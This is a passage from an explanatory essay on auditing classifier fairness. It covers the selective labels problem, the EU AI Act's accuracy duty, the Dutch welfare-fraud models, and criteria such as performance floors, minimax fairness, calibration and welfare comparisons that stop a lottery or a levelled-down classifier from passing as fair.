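Auditors reasonably rely on selection rates because these are often all they have. An agency never learns whether the students it didn't check broke the rules, just as the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

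Suppose an agency checks 1,000 of 10,000 students and finds that 200 of them broke the rules. The selection rate is 10% and the precision is 20%. TPR and FPR also depend on how many of the 9,000 unchecked students broke the rules. The table gives three possibilities.

| Rule-breakers among the 9,000 unchecked students | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.2% | 0.92 |
| 270 | 43% | 8.4% | 0.34 |
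| 1,800 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The agency's records are the same in all three cases. In the first case, the profile found every rule-breaker and sent investigators to relatively few innocent students. In the last, 20% of the unchecked students also broke the rules, so the profile did no better than random selection. An auditor can learn little from a 20% hit rate without also knowing the rate of rule-breaking among people the profile did not select.

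Random checks can provide that comparison. If the agency checked 500 of the unselected students at random and found 15 rule-breakers, it could estimate that 3% of the 9,000, or 270, had broken the rules. That would put the profile in the second row. If the agency then switched to choosing all students for checks at random, it would find about 47 rule-breakers in 1,000 checks instead of 200.

The same sample would be too small to compare groups. If a minority made up a fifth of the students and broke the rules at the same rate as everyone else, the agency would expect to find only three rule-breakers from that minority. Auditors can therefore compare selection rates immediately, but they need a modest number of extra checks to estimate a profile's overall performance and many more to compare error rates between groups. This helps explain why comparing selection rates became the standard.

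Even complete outcome data can be distorted if investigators scrutinize some people more closely than others, as happens with arrest records. Selection rates avoid this problem because they do not use outcomes, but for the same reason they cannot be used to check whether the selections are accurate.

### A law that does ask for accuracy

By contrast, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used, whether or not the system selects groups at different rates.

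The requirement to declare accuracy makes it harder, but not impossible, to sell a random number generator as a classifier. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. Accuracy can also be high for a classifier that is useless. If a classifier rejected every young applicant at the bank, its provider could truthfully declare 90% accuracy for that group. Declaring the TPR and FPR as well would show that the classifier does not distinguish between applicants in the group.

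Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Two welfare systems of doubtful value

Two Dutch cities built models to find errors or fraud in welfare, and in both cases there were doubts about whether the model was useful at all, as well as whether it was fair.

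Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, that used 15 characteristics to flag welfare applications for further investigation. The developers excluded nationality, gender and age, but an early version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data until the gap had largely closed.

The city then tested Smart Check on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did without being better at finding those that had problems, and the city abandoned it.

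The comparison with caseworkers was as important as the comparison between groups. Even if the gap between groups had stayed closed, the city would have had little reason to use a model that led to more investigations and no better results. This does not show that Smart Check was on the chance line, since caseworkers may do better than chance, and so may a model that only matches them. But reweighting could not have guaranteed a useful model, because it is meant to change who bears the errors and need not give the model new information about who has made a mistake.

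Rotterdam used its model for several years, until 2021. It ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and the city investigated people near the top of the list. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of the recipients, and its training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations. The city suspended the model after Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned of possible bias.

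In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an analysis of the model, which they had obtained together with its training data. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could each raise a person's score. Experts the journalists consulted judged that the model predicted little better than random selection.

An audit of selection rates would have been useful here because it would probably have shown that the model selected some groups much more often than others. But correcting the selection rates would have left the city with a complicated and expensive system that did little better than random selection. Weak prediction also makes the disparity harder to defend. An agency might argue that a profile that finds many more violations than chance justifies some difference between groups, but it cannot make that argument for one that finds hardly any more.

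### Whether disparity audits should test accuracy at all

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst, 2022) makes a general criticism that applies to cases like these. It argues that debates about AI ethics often assume a system works, and then ask whether its use is fair or who should control it. Many deployed systems do not work. Some attempt an impossible task, some have design faults or fail in use, and some never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The harm from such systems does not depend on a difference between groups, so an audit that looks only for differences can miss it.

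A reasonable defence of disparity audits is that lawmakers designed them to detect discrimination, not to certify quality. An employer that hires by lottery may be foolish, but it is not treating anyone worse because of race or sex, so the lottery should pass a discrimination audit. Employers also have their own reasons to want good staff, so the law may not need to protect them from bad software.

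The history of American law supports this defence up to a point. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, and the Court objected because these requirements excluded more Black workers and were also not significantly related to doing the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under the Civil Rights Act the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Under the Guidelines, an employer normally has to answer that question only when there is a disparity, so an agency that stops looking for disparities loses its usual reason to ask it.

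Self-interest does not reliably stop organizations from using or selling inaccurate software. An employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have performed, so it may not notice that its software selects at random. A public agency that investigates innocent people bears only part of the resulting harm. A vendor can advertise a good impact ratio to customers who take it as a sign of quality.

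The defence also fails when a tool works for one group but selects at random from another, as the college's classifier did with Black applicants. This is discrimination by any ordinary standard. But if an employer's software did the same and accepted 30% of each group, the impact ratio would be 1.00, and an auditor who calculated only that ratio would report no disparity.

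## Measures that exclude the trivial solution

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a lottery from passing as a fair classifier, and four cases help to test them. In the first three, the bank decides without learning anything about individual applicants. It can draw lots (classifier A), accept everyone, or use the base-rate score with a threshold of 0.25, which accepts every experienced worker and no young worker. The fourth case is the levelled-down classifier from the post-processing example, where the correction lowered group 1's accuracy from 90% to 60% to match group 2's. With a J of 0.2, this classifier is still above the chance line, but it discards most of the information the organisation had about group 1.

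### Choosing the best of the fair classifiers

Hardt and colleagues' own safeguard was to look for the fair classifier that does the least damage:

minimise expected loss, subject to TPR₁ = TPR₂ and FPR₁ = FPR₂

A wasted file costs the bank 1 unit and a missed repayer costs it 3. The bank loses 6,360 units with classifier A, 5,800 by accepting everyone, and 3,720 with classifier B. All three options satisfy equalized odds, so the bank should pick the one with the smallest loss, B.

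This method never has to select a random classifier, but it may select one that gives everyone the same decision. If the bank also required exact statistical parity, B would no longer qualify, and the bank could do no better than accept everyone. In the post-processing example, the method selects the levelled-down classifier.

Even the best of the permitted classifiers may be poor. Publishing its loss next to the loss from the better constant classifier can help readers judge how poor it is. B's loss is 36% lower than the loss from accepting everyone. If statistical parity were also required, the reduction would be zero.

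### A minimum standard for every group

A performance floor requires every group g to reach some fixed level:

TPR_g ≥ t, or J_g ≥ j

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes such floors, which it calls "minimum rate constraints", as an alternative to equality. Lowering one group's rate does not help another group reach a floor, so developers have no direct reason to do it. On the Adult Income data, enforcing statistical parity steadily lowered the selection rate of the better-off group. Raising a floor on the selection rate instead increased the worse-off group's rate until it matched the better-off group's, after which both rose together. Accuracy fell, because more than three quarters of the people in the data are negatives and selecting many people therefore means making many mistakes.

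Requiring J to be above any positive minimum excludes the whole chance line, but a minimum TPR does not exclude the trivial solution, because accepting everyone gives a TPR of 1. A minimum TPR can even move a group closer to the chance line. In the post-processing example, raising group 2's TPR to 0.9 lowered its J from 0.2 to 0.05. That might be worthwhile in cancer screening, the kind of case the paper addresses, if the hospital can afford the extra follow-up tests.

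A single floor for all groups still permits some levelling down. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit, gives the example of a minimum TPR of 0.7 in every group of a skin-disease dataset, and warns that a group above the floor may drop towards it if that improves overall accuracy. Likewise, a J floor of 0.2 permits the levelled-down classifier. A floor of 0.3 excludes it, but no correction of the original marks can meet that floor, because group 2's J cannot exceed 0.2. The organisation would have to find better data or stop using the classifier for group 2.

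*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. If group 1's baseline were its original J of 0.8, the organisation could not equalize the odds until group 2's J had also reached at least 0.8.

J is sometimes the wrong measure. The bank's rule with the very high threshold had a J of only 0.019, although 40 of its 44 positive predictions were correct. In a case like that, a floor on the AUC of the underlying score makes more sense. Critics can object that any particular floor is arbitrary, but someone has to decide what performance is too poor, because an equality criterion alone allows any level.

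Floors are also hard to verify for small groups. B's measured J of 0.40 among young workers is compatible with a true value between about 0.33 and 0.47, so the bank could not be confident that B meets a floor of 0.35.

### Helping the worst-off group without needless harm

Minimax fairness looks for the classifier whose worst group does as well as possible:

minimise the largest error_g over all groups g

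In the post-processing example, the largest error is group 2's 40%, both before and after the correction, so plain minimax ranks the original classifier and the levelled-down one equally. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, break the tie by ruling out any classifier for which an available alternative is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They call this condition "no unnecessary harm", and the levelled-down classifier violates it. They also prove that no group has a lower error under an equal-error classifier than under the one their method selects. If a policymaker still insists on equality, the organisation can start from the minimax Pareto classifier and deliberately raise the error for the better-off groups, which at least makes the harm to them obvious.

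Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, also study a version with a cap:

minimise overall error, subject to error_g ≤ γ for every group g

With a cap of 40%, this selects the original classifier, which is wrong for 25% of people overall, rather than the levelled-down one, which is wrong for 40%. They compared plain minimax with an equal-error method on COMPAS, protecting groups by race and by sex at once, and measured errors on the training data. Under minimax, the worst group's error was about 32.5% and other groups' errors were as low as 29.5%. The equal-error method gave every group an error of 38% to 39%, so every group had a lower error under minimax.

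With three or more groups, minimax still minimises only the highest group error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore minimises the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on.

In the bank example, the choice of error measure causes a more serious problem. B is wrong for 30% of each group. Using B for experienced workers and rejecting all young ones would be wrong for 30% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones. Judged by error rate, B therefore does needless harm to young workers, and the bank should reject all of them. The bank can avoid this conclusion by using the average of the false positive and false negative rates, (1 − J)/2, which is 0.5 for every classifier on the chance line and 0.3 for B.

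Minimising only one kind of error is worse still because, as Diana and colleagues point out, a classifier that flags nobody has an FPR of zero in every group. They suggest capping the FPR and minimising overall error instead. On COMPAS, an FPR cap of zero gave an overall error of 44%, and a cap of 5% gave 39%.

A related rule compares a new classifier with an existing one, h₀:

error_g(new) ≤ error_g(h₀) for every group g

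Tan and colleagues' image benchmark uses this no-harm condition. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) adds a fairness constraint to the condition, such as maximising the worst group's performance, and trains a separate classifier for each group on shared features. The no-harm condition only requires each group to do as well as it did under the existing system, h₀, so if h₀ guesses for group 2, a new system that also guesses will pass.

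A guarantee of no harm may also fail on new data. In a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, a method called DFR improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, which they also used to choose between versions of each method. On test data, it improved results for both groups on only two datasets. Across all methods, validation and test results led to the same conclusion in 49 of 90 combinations.

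Some people would object to banning levelling down altogether, because it can be a form of protest. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* describes how Benton County in Oregon, when sued to stop it from extending marriage to same-sex couples, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the courts had settled the state's law. But the county did this openly and temporarily, while developers who level down mostly do so without noticing.

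### Adding predictive parity or calibration

Adding predictive parity (PPV₁ = PPV₂) excludes the lottery when base rates differ, as they do at the bank. It still permits the levelled-down classifier, because that classifier's positive predictions are correct equally often in both groups. Calibration also excludes classifier A, but it permits the base-rate score.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, get around the conflict between calibration and equalized odds by requiring calibration only of the score and equalized odds only of the marks. Everyone faces the same cutoff c. They prove that a classifier's marks can come from a calibrated score in this way exactly when, in every group:

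PPV_g ≥ c and NPV_g > 1 − c

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative predictions that are correct. A lottery always fails a test that requires the people it accepts to repay at a rate of at least c and the people it rejects to repay at a rate below c, because both groups repay at the same rate b.

At the bank, a file is worth examining if the applicant has at least a 25% chance of repaying, so c is 0.25. Accepting everyone fails because only 10% of young workers repay, and rejecting everyone fails because a third of experienced workers repay. The base-rate score is calibrated but violates equalized odds. The combined requirement therefore excludes all three.

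It also sets a floor on J. With the bank's base rates and cutoff, the two conditions become:

TPR / FPR ≥ 3 and (1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > 1.5

Together these require a J of more than about 0.29. B fails despite its J of 0.4, because its TPR is only 2.33 times its FPR. B would pass if its FPR were lowered from 0.3 to 0.2.

The protection works only if the cutoff lies between the two base rates. If c were 0.5, everyone's base-rate score would be below it, so the bank would reject everyone. The score would still be calibrated and the error rates would be equal. The costs determine the cutoff, so the bank cannot move it at will, but an auditor can easily check where it lies and require a minimum J if necessary.

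### Publishing the whole curve

Instead of reporting one classifier, an organisation can report the best performance it can reach for each permitted gap ε:

best(ε) = highest performance among classifiers with gap ≤ ε

In the post-processing example, average accuracy is 60% at a gap of zero, 62.5% at 0.05 and 75% at 0.30. Lotteries and constant classifiers also have a gap of zero, but their accuracy is 50%. The levelled-down classifier is therefore 10 percentage points more accurate than guessing and 15 points less accurate than the original. A report that gave only the gap would omit both comparisons. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* plots a similar curve for the Adult Income data, with a constant classifier at the perfectly fair end.

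A curve built from one developer's models may be worse than the best achievable curve. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows how to find the best curve that any method could reach with the same features. It proves that the best rules apply a separate threshold for each group to people's probabilities of a positive outcome. An auditor can therefore try every pair of thresholds on a fine grid and discard any rule that another beats on both fairness and performance. The auditor needs only the distribution of these probabilities in each group, not the developer's model.

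On the Adult Income data, their curve was better than a published training method's, even at the most accurate point, where fairness did not affect the rule. Their theorem covers one fairness gap at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which has two. Cruz and Hardt's linear program can compute that curve from group thresholds.

People can still choose a poor point on a curve, and developers can influence the curve by choosing which models to include. Reporting standards can limit the second problem. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items that every audit should disclose. These include all the methods the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, the accuracy of the worst-off group next to overall accuracy, and how often which group is worst off changes.

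The study's results show why such context matters. Repeating a complete audit with a different random seed changed the recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons. Equalized-odds thresholds often narrowed a gap by race or sex, but accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of those cases. The nine items don't include a comparison with a constant classifier, which would be easy to add.

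### Comparing benefits and harms

Error rates don't record how much a decision matters to the person affected. Wilms and Heitz give each of the four outcomes a value v and compare each group's average:

welfare_g = b × [TPR × v(TP) + (1 − TPR) × v(FN)] + (1 − b) × [FPR × v(FP) + (1 − FPR) × v(TN)]

If every positive decision is worth 1 and every negative one 0, average welfare equals the selection rate. For a treatment that saves sick people but has severe side effects for healthy ones, a true positive is worth 1, a false positive −1, and leaving someone untreated 0. With these values, average welfare in the post-processing example is 0.40 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2. The correction lowers group 1's average to 0.10. Every lottery and both constant classifiers have an average welfare of 0.

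Comparing total welfare shows the harm done by the levelled-down classifier, but requiring equal welfare does not exclude that classifier. Requiring equality can even lead to worse decisions than a lottery. In a simulated example with the same treatment values, Wilms and Heitz found that the decision-maker's best way to make welfare nearly equal was to accept the members of one group with lower chances of success and reject those with higher chances.

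Maximising the welfare of the worst-off group avoids some of this problem. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that giving this aim more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate, if acceptance never leaves a person worse off than rejection would. Giving equality more weight, however, can lower the better-off group's rate.

An organisation can also check whether its classifier produces more benefit in each group than the better of the two constant classifiers, which select everyone or no one. A random classifier cannot pass this check, because its expected benefit is a weighted average of theirs. B also fails. Among experienced workers it earns the bank 3,000 units, compared with 2,000 for examining every file, but among young workers it loses 120, compared with zero for examining none.

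That result includes only the bank's money. If a mortgage were also worth 1 unit to each applicant who repays it, B would gain 20 units among young workers and pass. The main objection to welfare measures is that such small changes in the assumed values can reverse the result. One possible reply, based on Wilms and Heitz's framework, is that the usual criteria also depend on assumed values. Comparing selection rates, for example, treats a loan as equally good for someone who repays and someone who defaults. It is better to publish the values and show how the result changes with them.

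### The four cases compared

In the first three columns, the bank could use B instead. In the last, the organisation could keep the original classifier.

| Requirement | Lottery (A) | Accept everyone | Base-rate score | Levelled-down classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss under equalized odds | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| TPR of at least 0.3 in every group | allowed | allowed | excluded | allowed |
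| J of at least 0.2 in every group | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Lowest worst-group error | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed (tie) |
| Lowest worst-group error, no needless harm | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Predictive parity | excluded | excluded | undefined | allowed |
| Calibration in every group | excluded | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Calibrated score, equalized odds for marks | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
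| Curve of fairness against performance | below the curve | below the curve | below the curve | on the curve |
| More benefit than the better constant in every group | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Highest total benefit | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The levelled-down classifier is much harder to exclude than the lottery. Only two of the requirements exclude it, and both restore the original classifier, which is still wrong for 40% of group 2.

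### Better predictions for the worst-predicted group

The remaining remedy is to improve the data and keep the measures unchanged. Suppose new features move group 2 from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.25, 0.75), which raises its J from 0.2 to 0.5, while group 1 stays at (0.1, 0.9).

| | Group 2 at J = 0.2 | Group 2 at J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest J the groups can share | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy in each group under equalized odds | 60% | 75% |
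| Mistakes among 2,000 people under equalized odds | 800 | 500 |
| Average accuracy without a correction | 75% | 82.5% |

If group 2's new FPR is between about 0.06 and 0.44, group 1 can already reach the new point, so the joint limit rises by as much as group 2's J. Equalized odds still lowers group 1's accuracy from 90% to 75%, but it now reduces average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points instead of 15. Without any correction, the improvement helps group 2 and doesn't affect group 1.

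Noriega-Campero and colleagues built a system that collects extra information about hard cases. It adds one fact about a person at a time and stops once the predicted probability is high enough or low enough. One version picks the fact with the largest expected effect on the prediction. The people who are hardest to classify therefore have to provide the most information, which may take up their time, cost them money or reduce their privacy.

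Reich and Vijaykumar prove that more informative features can only make it easier to combine calibrated scores with equal error rates. In a lending application with applicants of different educational backgrounds, they compared their method with the common practice of leaving out sensitive features. Their method earned the lender more and gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan.

Sometimes no available data will help, as with the less predictable coins in Hedden's room B. *Classification* suggests that if nobody can improve the error rates for one group, it is questionable whether the organisation should use machine learning for that decision.
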